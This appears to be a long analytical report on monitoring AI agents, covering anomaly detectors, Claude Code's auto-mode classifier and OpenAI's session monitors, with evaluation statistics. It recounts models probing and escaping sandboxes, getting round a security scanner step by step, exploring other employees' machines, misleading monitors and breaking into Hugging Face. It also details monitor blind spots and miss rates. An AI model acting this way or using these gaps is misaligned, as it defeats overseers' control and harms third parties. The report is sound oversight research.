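Most of these detectors learned to find failure, but a risk monitor needs to find harm. Calling both "anomalies" overstates how much they overlap. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed sessions and found that the agent had put the customer's goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11 percent). In the others, it had stopped or handed the customer to a human. An agent that hands off a customer has failed its task but may have behaved safely.

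A dangerous session can also be successful. Mythos 5, for example, carried out its PyPI attack with considerable competence. The problem also appears on τ-bench, an ordinary benchmark. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found breaches of procedure, such as skipped policy checks, in 27 to 78 percent of the sessions it had counted as successes. A baseline learned from successful sessions would include these breaches as normal conduct.

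Each result's relevance to risk depends on what the study counted as an anomaly. In the IBM-led study by Pathak and colleagues, anomalies were loops, errors and wrong turns. In TrajAD, they were failed tasks, wasted steps and sessions that continued when they should have stopped. TraceAegis comes closest to testing for danger, since some of its abnormal sessions contained searches for sensitive files or attempts to write malicious scripts. But it also counted misdirecting a patient with back pain as an anomaly, and its overall score doesn't separate harmful conduct from mistakes.

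An operator can still use a failure detector to find sessions worth reading, because a stuck agent may start looking for ways around its limits. Estimating how much dangerous conduct the detectors would catch would take a seeded test, because the detection rates in these studies don't measure that.

### Cold start

All of these methods need some history, which a new agent lacks. *agentnorm*, an open-source monitoring package, comes with a published test of this case, which its developer ran on tens of real sessions from a single deployment. The developer trained five detectors on one group of agents, then ran them on harmless sessions from an agent outside that group.

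| Detector | What it looks for | Harmless sessions flagged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Much more data than usual | 0 percent | Pool data across agents |
| Sequence | An unusual order of tools | 0 percent | Pool data across agents |
| Scope | Data belonging to another customer | 0 percent | Check permissions directly |
| New tool | A tool the agent has never used | 100 percent | Pool data across agents |
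| Rate | A large change in the number of calls | 53.6 percent | Suppress the signal |

The new-tool detector fired every time because every tool was new for that agent. Since one alarm was enough to flag a session, the suite flagged every harmless session. After the developer applied the remedies in the last column, it flagged none.

Pooling fills the gaps in an agent's history with data from other agents. A standard way to do this is a weighted average,

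$$\text{expected value} = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + k\,m}{n + k},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the agent's own average over $n$ sessions, $m$ is the average for all agents, and $k$ determines how slowly the agent's own data take over. Suppose agents typically retrieve 100 records per session, a newcomer averages 400, and $k$ is 20. After five sessions the detector expects 160 records from it, and after a hundred it expects 350.

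Pooling works only if the other agents are comparable. When a customer-service agent first opens a payment tool that the finance agents use every day, a pooled detector may classify this as normal. AEBA, an internet draft by one company, proposes comparing each agent with a narrower peer group of similar agents. An internet draft is a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it has no official standing. Comparing an agent with close peers also brings back the problem from the Hugging Face attack, in which most of the agents in the group took part.

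Checking permissions directly needs no history. According to its developer, agentnorm detected a real permissions fault in which an agent working for one customer retrieved another customer's data.

The developer suppressed the rate detector because agents differ too much in their normal number of calls. A sorting agent may make three calls and a reporting agent forty. Suppressing the detector stops the false alarms but also lets some bursts of repeated calls go undetected. In a later test, the developer planted such bursts in simulated sessions. The package caught every burst of ten identical calls by agents with a history, but none by new agents in 1,000 sessions.

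The rarer the operator wants false alarms to be, the longer the cold start lasts. Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector ranked new sessions nearly as well with five successful sessions as with 21. But ranking sessions is easier than deciding when to raise an alarm. To flag only 1 normal session in 500, a detector needs a threshold based on the most unusual of 500 normal sessions, so agentnorm warns its user if it has fewer than 500 for setting the threshold.

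The developer reports that agents change version weekly, and it restarts the baseline after each change of model, prompt or permitted tools. With weekly restarts, an agent that runs fewer than about 70 sessions a day would never reach the 500 sessions needed to leave cold start.

### Are agents more predictable than people?

These studies show how much an agent's conduct shifts when its model, prompt or task changes. None of them compares agents with people directly, so they don't directly test one argument for learned baselines, which is that an agent should be easier to predict than an employee because it has a defined job and doesn't get bored, fall ill or change careers.

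Changing an agent's model can alter some of its habits but not others. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) examined coding agents that thousands of developers use at Meta. It used language models to classify each session and compared two versions of Claude.

| Behaviour | Sessions with Sonnet 4.5 | Sessions with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 18.7 percent | 13.2 percent |
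| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Got stuck in a loop | 2.2 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Repeatedly failed to use a tool | 11.0 percent | 11.1 percent |

The newer model followed instructions better but got stuck in loops about 65 percent more often, so a detector that had learned the old rate of loops would have raised more alarms after the change. A clean baseline is also hard to collect. In the study's sample of about 43,000 sessions, the classifiers found some misbehaviour in 29 percent, so a detector that learned from all ordinary traffic would treat a good deal of misbehaviour as normal.

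Pathak and colleagues varied the standing instructions in their tests from vague to strict, because different wording can lead an agent to take different steps. They add that the steps may vary even when the model, instructions and request are all the same. The other party to a conversation can also affect detection. When Naagarajan and Streif changed only the model that played the customer, the AUROC of a detector based on the agent's text fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the detector based on activations barely changed.

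A change of task seems to weaken detectors most. Advani's detectors had an AUROC of about 0.9 on agents built on models they had not seen. When they were trained on airline sessions and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, one of them recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, failing airline sessions were longer than successful ones, while failing retail sessions were slightly shorter, so a rule about session length learned in one domain would be backwards in the other.

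So the claim is plausible for an agent with one model, one prompt and a fixed workflow, like the clinic agent, but doubtful for a general assistant whose users can ask for anything. An update can also change every copy of an agent at once, whereas employees tend to change their habits one at a time, so the rest of the staff remain a usable baseline.

An operator can run a new version of an agent on thousands of practice tasks before anyone depends on it, which no employer can do with a new recruit. Naagarajan and Streif ran a small model through 500 tasks in about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. Practice runs could give a detector its first baseline, provided the tasks resemble the agent's real work and someone checks that the agent's conduct in them is acceptable.

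## Screening each action: Claude Code's auto mode

A monitor that compares an agent's actions with what the user authorised can start work in the agent's first session. It doesn't need a baseline learned from past sessions, which can go out of date with every update to the agent. Auto mode uses this kind of monitor. It is a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's program in which Claude writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. A second language model, the classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks the ones it judges dangerous before they run.

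In auto mode, a classifier replaces the person clicking "approve". In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. People who face many requests stop paying close attention to them, and some turn the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents auto mode as a compromise between approving every step by hand and running without approvals. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

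### From a tool call to a decision

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code keeps a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and lets them run. It also follows the user's rules, such as one that always allows a particular test command. It suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run any program, because such a rule would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier.

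The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of these files, so they can review a change later and undo it. Anthropic now makes an exception for a list of protected files. All other actions go to the classifier, including running shell commands, making web requests, changing anything outside the project and launching subagents, which are additional agents that take on part of the task.

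The classifier works in two stages. First, a quick filter, instructed to block if in doubt, gives a one-word answer. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If not, the model reads the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Reasoning takes more time and compute, so it is used only for the few actions that the filter flags.

Both stages apply written rules, which Anthropic ranks as follows:

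1. Hard blocks apply whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending confidential data outside the organisation.
2. Soft blocks cover destructive or risky actions, such as changing a live system or force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a piece of code.
3. Exceptions override soft blocks. One allows the agent to install software that the project already lists.
4. A user's explicit request for that exact action also overrides a soft block.

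The last rule is the hardest to apply, because the classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and an action can help with the user's goal without being authorised. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

This screening does not require a record of the agent's own past conduct. Its rules draw on Anthropic's internal log of other agents that went too far, much as an insurer scores a new driver using other drivers' records. One agent in the log uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database.

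### "Clean up old branches"

In another entry in the log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it may exist only on the user's computer or on a server shared with colleagues. Claude listed the branches on the server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

Under auto mode, the agent could still list the branches, because listing changes nothing. The delete command would go to the classifier along with the user's request. Deleting branches from a shared server is destructive and irreversible, so a soft block applies, and the classifier must check for explicit permission. The user asked for a clean-up but named no branches, and may have meant only the ones on their own computer. The classifier should therefore block the command.

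The agent then receives the reason for the block. It could delete old local branches instead, or ask the user what they meant. If the user then named the server branches to delete, that would count as permission. Anthropic requires the user to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't count as permission unless the user also says which branch. The permission normally covers one action.

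In a later case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. A learned baseline might have missed this, since an agent that manages accounts could have good reasons to assign the same role on another day.

### What the classifier reads

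The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to argue that the user had implicitly agreed to an action, or that a file belonged to it and it could delete it. Mythos 5's claims about a simulation misled other monitors in this way.

Anthropic also removes the results of most tool calls from the classifier's input, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection) that could mislead the classifier. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

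In the company's other tests, including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far, possibly because a short record is easier to read. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Because tool results are removed, the classifier can't tell where a fact came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's owner or guessed. It also doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so it misses warnings there, such as Mythos 5's early remark about its PyPI package. Anthropic treats reading the reasoning as a separate, complementary check. Anthropic has also restored some facts that the agent doesn't write itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code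 checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

Subagents need an extra check for a similar reason. The main agent's orders appear in a subagent's record where a user's message would normally be, so almost anything the subagent did would look authorised. The classifier therefore examines the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the subagent's actions again at the end.

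### The March 2026 results

In March 2026 Anthropic reported three tests of the classifier. The first measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. The second used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user wanted. The third used 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
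| Harmless real calls blocked | 8.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6 percent | 17 percent |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8 percent | 5.7 percent |

The slower review removed about 95 percent of the filter's false alarms, but it also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push.

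Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate on overeager actions "the honest number", and it is more informative than the result on synthetic leaks because the actions were real. But with only 52 cases, the estimate is imprecise. Nine misses would give a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent.

The figure may also be optimistic. Anthropic drew the 52 actions from those an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the quick filter on this set, and systems tend to do better on the cases they were tuned on than on new ones.

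Precision depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous, which Anthropic didn't report. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of a million calls, the classifier would block 830 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and 3,996 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{830}{830 + 3{,}996} \approx 17 \text{ percent}.$$

The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects precision, which would be about 19 percent with a miss rate of 9 percent and about 15 percent with a miss rate of 30 percent. If only 1 call in 10,000 were dangerous, precision would fall to 2 percent.

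### Why a false block costs only a retry

If five out of six blocks are mistakes, a person investigating each one would soon stop taking them seriously, as Axelsson expected of security officers. Auto mode avoids this by returning the block to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the restriction. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds another way, so a false block only means a single retry.

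This matters most in long sessions. If a session sends 100 harmless actions to the classifier, and each has an independent 0.4 percent chance of being falsely blocked, the chance of at least one false block is 33 percent. A monitor that ended the session at every block would wrongly end about a third of these sessions.

Retries also give an agent more chances to do harm. If it tries three versions of a dangerous action and the classifier has an independent 17 percent chance of missing each, at least one version would get through 43 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the agent often gives up the dangerous approach and the classifier is likely to judge similar commands the same way.

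Anthropic limits this risk by counting blocked actions. After three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Originally, if a session was running without a user, Claude Code ended it at the limit. Now the agent keeps working, although the blocked action still doesn't run. This weakens the safeguard where it seems most useful, because nobody is watching an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions.

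### People and the classifier on the same commands

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic took this as a sign that many were clicking without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every request if almost all of them were harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, but people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

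The company therefore ran a seeded test. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study and worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands. Its published totals give the following breakdown.

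| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent. If a user had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share caught would have risen only to 89.6 percent.

Fatigue seems to explain part of the gap. Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Shorter sessions wouldn't have solved the problem, though, because testers missed most dangerous commands even when they were fresh. TSA had no comparable data on its officers.

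The design has several weaknesses. The testers had none of their own code at risk and might have read more carefully on a real project. They knew they were in an evaluation, though not what it measured, which could have made them more alert or more trusting. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like a reasonable next step. The classifier's 89 percent therefore doesn't justify discarding the 17 percent miss rate from March.

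Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless requests in this study. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The classifier's low false positive rate in March makes it unlikely that excessive blocking explains its lead, but that rate came from a different version of the classifier doing different work.

The result supports auto mode over approving actions inattentively, as many people do. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off, and for those users even a mediocre classifier would be an improvement. But in March, Anthropic conceded that a careful reviewer would arguably be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted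 the case against constant approval but pointed to the 11 percent of commands that still got through and asked for more independent confirmation.

### Real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

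These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk in an ordinary session. If auto mode sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as sessions with manual approval, auto mode would have had more serious harm per session, despite its lower percentage. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions. TSA's validation study had a similar problem because it analysed only passengers whom officers had already selected. Claude Code users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

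Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, created harder test cases by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught.

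Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. This total includes the attacks Anthropic used to improve the classifier, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the classifier improved in general. Anthropic didn't say whether the new version also blocked harmless actions more often. It warned that the 7 percent doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

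Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. None of the attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, with auto mode off, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without auto mode, the test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds.

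### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Measuring the Permission Gate* as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for four routine tasks: cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and deleting branches. The goal was always clear, but they varied how precisely the request identified the target, how many items the action could affect, and how much was at stake.

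Each request had a list of the items the agent was allowed to change and those it had to leave alone. In one task, the agent was authorised to cancel a single old job, but the system also contained an active job, a shared job and one with a nearly identical name. A language model compared each action with the list, and its judgements matched a human reviewer's on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

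| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0 percent) | 22 of 111 (19.8 percent) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3 percent) | 22 of 69 (31.9 percent) |

The other 93 actions were edits to files inside the project, which Claude Code allowed without running the classifier. In this test environment, project files stored the state of the jobs and services. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a change, it often edited the file directly. Allowing edits without this check is reasonable when a person will review the code before anyone uses it, but much less so when a file controls a running system.

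More worryingly, the second row of the table shows that the classifier blocked 30 percent of the unauthorised actions that reached it and 32 percent of the authorised ones. On these tasks, a block gave almost no information about whether the user had authorised the action. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier tended to block commands affecting many items and allow those with a single target, even when that target was wrong. When the stakes were higher, the share of authorised actions it blocked (the false positive rate) rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent. The researchers suggest that the classifier was judging how broad an action looked instead of checking whether its target was authorised.

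This is compatible with Anthropic's 17 percent, because the two tests used very different work. More than half of the actions in the stress test were unauthorised, while dangerous actions in ordinary traffic are presumably rare. The stress test's requests also left out details that the classifier needed, and even if the agent looked up who owned a job, the classifier never saw the answer. The stress test counted any change outside the authorised list as a miss, including the deletion of a minor file on a development system, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that had struck someone as dangerous.

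The evidence is limited because Ji and colleagues tested only one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran each request once, and used simulated command-line tools instead of real ones. Anthropic has also changed the rules and the classifier's model since April.

However, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which shares several researchers with the stress test, describes harmless but underspecified instructions as common in operational work. It found that coding agents built on a range of models consistently overstepped what the user had intended. Users who give vague instructions about shared systems should therefore expect a miss rate above 17 percent, though nobody has measured how far above. The easiest remedy is to name the target, which gives the classifier something definite to compare the action with.

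### Judging a command by its effects

A precise request doesn't help the classifier if the command does more than it appears to. Programmers often type "make clean" to remove temporary files, but a separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. The same command may remove only temporary files in one project and delete the source code in another. A classifier that reads only the request and the command can't tell these cases apart.

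Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, propose running the command before deciding. Their system, Caper, works as follows:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It writes a short report of the files the command changed, any passwords or keys it read and any connections it attempted.
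4. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also deletes or overwrites a file that the user never mentioned. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but without the hidden damage. The safe versions are a good control because a monitor that blocks everything would look perfect if tested only on the dangerous tasks.

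| Monitor | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 percent | |
| Auto mode | 62.7 percent | 3.9 percent |
| Caper's approver, without a report | 17.6 percent | 61.8 percent |
| Caper's approver, with predicted effects | 3.9 percent | 61.8 percent |
| Caper's approver, with observed effects | 7.8 percent | 1.0 percent |

Without the report, a monitor could be lenient or strict, but it had little basis for distinguishing a dangerous task from its harmless counterpart. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm but not false blocks, and observing the effects was the only approach that reduced both.

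For the auto mode row, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's rules with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the row does not measure Anthropic's product as customers use it. The comparison is still informative about the method. When they replaced the classifier inside Claude Code with Caper and kept the same models, harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent.

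The team that built Caper to catch hidden damage also created these tasks. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, a benchmark by other researchers that covers leaks, deletions and weakened security. Harm occurred in 19.7 percent of tasks with no monitor, 14.8 percent with auto mode and 6.7 percent with Caper. The agent safely finished 48.6 percent of tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4 percent with no monitor, because it declined or stopped to ask more often.

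Who judges the effects, and when, also matters. An earlier system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo any damage. With YoloFS, 35.3 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

Caper's false positive rate is promising but uncertain. Caper blocked only one of 102 harmless twins, but the 95 percent interval for the rate reaches 5.3 percent. It blocked the harmful command in 84 percent of the dangerous tasks. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous and these rates held in ordinary use, about 8 percent of its blocks would be correct. The checks are fairly quick, with a median of about three seconds to decide and another half second to run an allowed command in the container.

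The approach works best when a monitor can undo an action. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email or a payment, so it has to block network access while the command runs. This restriction suits an agent that compiles code better than one that issues refunds. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs. Because Caper checks each command separately, several acceptable commands could still add up to a harmful change.

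## Monitoring whole sessions: OpenAI's agents in 2026

A monitor that checks each action separately can approve every step of a session that ends badly. OpenAI encountered this problem while its employees were trying out an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model did things that the company's existing evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI noticed because internal use was limited and monitored, and it suspended access while it changed the model and its safeguards.

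Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published the result.

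OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. An alert during the hour when the model was probing its sandbox could have prevented the release, but one after publication would have been too late to keep the result private.

### How acceptable steps add up

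Suppose a company lets an agent read its customer database and edit its public website. If the agent copies customers' home addresses from the database to the website, it has leaked them, even though it had permission for each step. A screen that examines only the website edit cannot determine where the text came from.

OpenAI describes a real case of this kind, in which a model that was supposed to solve a problem instead tried to retrieve successful solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A security scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then got around the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. Its comments to the user and its reasoning both stated that this was the purpose of the steps. A monitor that read the session would have had plain evidence of intent, while the scanner checked only for one forbidden item.

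Auto mode's classifier receives the agent's earlier tool calls but evaluates one action at a time. OpenAI wanted its monitor to address a broader question: "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

Reading the whole session can also clear an agent of suspicion. A command that deletes a folder looks dangerous on its own, but not if the agent created the folder an hour earlier for temporary files. In principle, a session monitor could therefore have both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a monitor of single actions. But it has much more to read. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and it trained the new model to do better. A monitor built from a language model may have the same weakness and could overlook a restriction that the user set twenty hours earlier.

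### Pausing the session

The monitor that OpenAI added checks the growing trace for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or one of the user's restrictions. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user can then inspect the agent's actions and let the work continue if the alarm was false.

A false alarm disrupts work more here than in auto mode, where the agent tries another approach. A session that pauses at two in the morning may stay idle until its owner wakes up. As a hypothetical example, suppose a monitor reviews a session every half hour and wrongly pauses it at 1 percent of reviews. A two-day session includes 96 reviews, so if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false pause is 62 percent. To bring that below 10 percent, the monitor could wrongly pause the session at only about 1 review in 900. OpenAI says that its first version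 was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no rates.

The user is in some ways a good judge, since nobody knows better what the agent's instructions meant. But most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. People may pay more attention to a rare pause than to frequent permission requests, though OpenAI hasn't published a test of this. The user also has little reason to object if the agent is helping them at a stranger's expense.

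### The first replay test

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model through them again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It didn't publish the number of cases, the number caught or the number of false alarms. With so few cases, even a good result would leave the miss rate very uncertain.

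OpenAI gave three examples of the misses. In one, the model started a second coding agent with the usual permission checks turned off, although the task didn't require this. In another, after a computing resource disappeared, the model began exploring other machines without a good reason, including some that belonged to other employees, but it failed to get into the employees' machines. In the third, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

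These cases did so little harm at least partly because the attempts failed. Driving researchers would call such events near misses and would want to know how often they end badly. OpenAI built the safeguards and also graded how serious their failures were. It may have had good reasons for its grades, but it published no criteria for them.

OpenAI also notes that the model didn't necessarily attempt the same misaligned action again in a replay, partly because its behaviour is random and partly because the recreated environment was imperfect. If a replay produces no alert, someone has to read the trace to find out whether the monitor missed something or the model behaved well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal to a model that its surroundings are artificial and change what it does. The direction of the change is hard to guess.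 In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases.

After the replay test, OpenAI restored limited access, and on July 20 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Without the number of sessions, nobody can calculate an upper limit on the incident rate from that record. The blogger thezvi welcomed the decision to withdraw a useful model, but argued that learning from deployment works only if the developer finds the underlying problem. Fixing each new symptom may leave the cause in place. OpenAI's additional training targeted part of the cause by trying to make the model less inclined to act without permission, but the company offered little evidence that it had succeeded.

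One day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Four layers and a human responder

OpenAI expanded its monitoring considerably after the attack and described the result on October 29 in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system has four automated layers, which use little computing power on most activity and much more on the few suspicious cases. NDTV Profit gives the following account of them:

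1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, examine the model's activations as it works. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the events behind a flag. It can read the available transcripts from the rest of the agent's work, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in isolation to examine evidence. Security investigators look for cases that need intervention, while alignment investigators look for conduct that deserves further study.
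4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person.

The last layer makes it harder for an agent's own account to mislead the monitor, as Mythos 5's did. A network log would show a connection to an outside system no matter what the agent had written.

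OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes don't flag. It does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the system. The sample does little to catch individual cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probes flag 900 of 1,000 stretches of risky activity. The sample adds 5 of the remaining 100. If each of the later layers then passes on 90 percent of the risky cases it receives, about 660 of the original 1,000 reach a person, compared with about 656 without the sample.

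The sample is more useful for discovering kinds of misconduct that the probes miss. If the probes miss one kind every time and it occurs 59 times, there is a 95 percent chance that the sample will include at least one occurrence, though the reviewing model still has to recognise it. The sample can also help OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss.

All internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the reviewing model. So do the most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The reviewer checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

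### Who receives the alerts

Where paging is turned on, high-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Because of false alarms, OpenAI hasn't turned on round-the-clock paging for everything. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page staff at night. Paging for other work is limited to office hours, and it is off for internal Codex use.

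This policy suggests that even after up to four layers of filtering, the system raises too many false alarms for OpenAI to wake its staff for most alerts. It also means that staff may respond slowly even when the monitor flags a problem quickly. An alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. Some critical alerts can pause the affected work automatically, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would also pause it if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

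OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and its post also describes audits of current internal traffic. Monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from tuning the monitoring instructions for Sol. The post doesn't give numerical detection rates, as Diario TI points out, so readers can't tell how much the Sol monitors missed.

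OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool access for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company monitored most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study risks from advanced AI, tested an earlier version of the system for three weeks in July and August. They found that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found weaknesses that could delay or prevent reviews. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these and is still working on one. The testers called the exercise a pilot, and OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential.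 They did not assess the later expansion, so their result is weak evidence about the current system, but it shows that a company can believe it is monitoring traffic that nobody is reviewing.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose letting independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. These include that the monitors cover all internal deployments, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. On the first claim OpenAI has published a good deal, but on the second it has published mainly examples. The third is difficult because OpenAI builds its monitors from its own models, which may share faults with the agents they review. Apollo Research, which is behind the proposal, has announced a pilot with OpenAI and so has an interest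 in the idea, but the claims are a sensible test for any monitor.

### Keeping the reasoning informative

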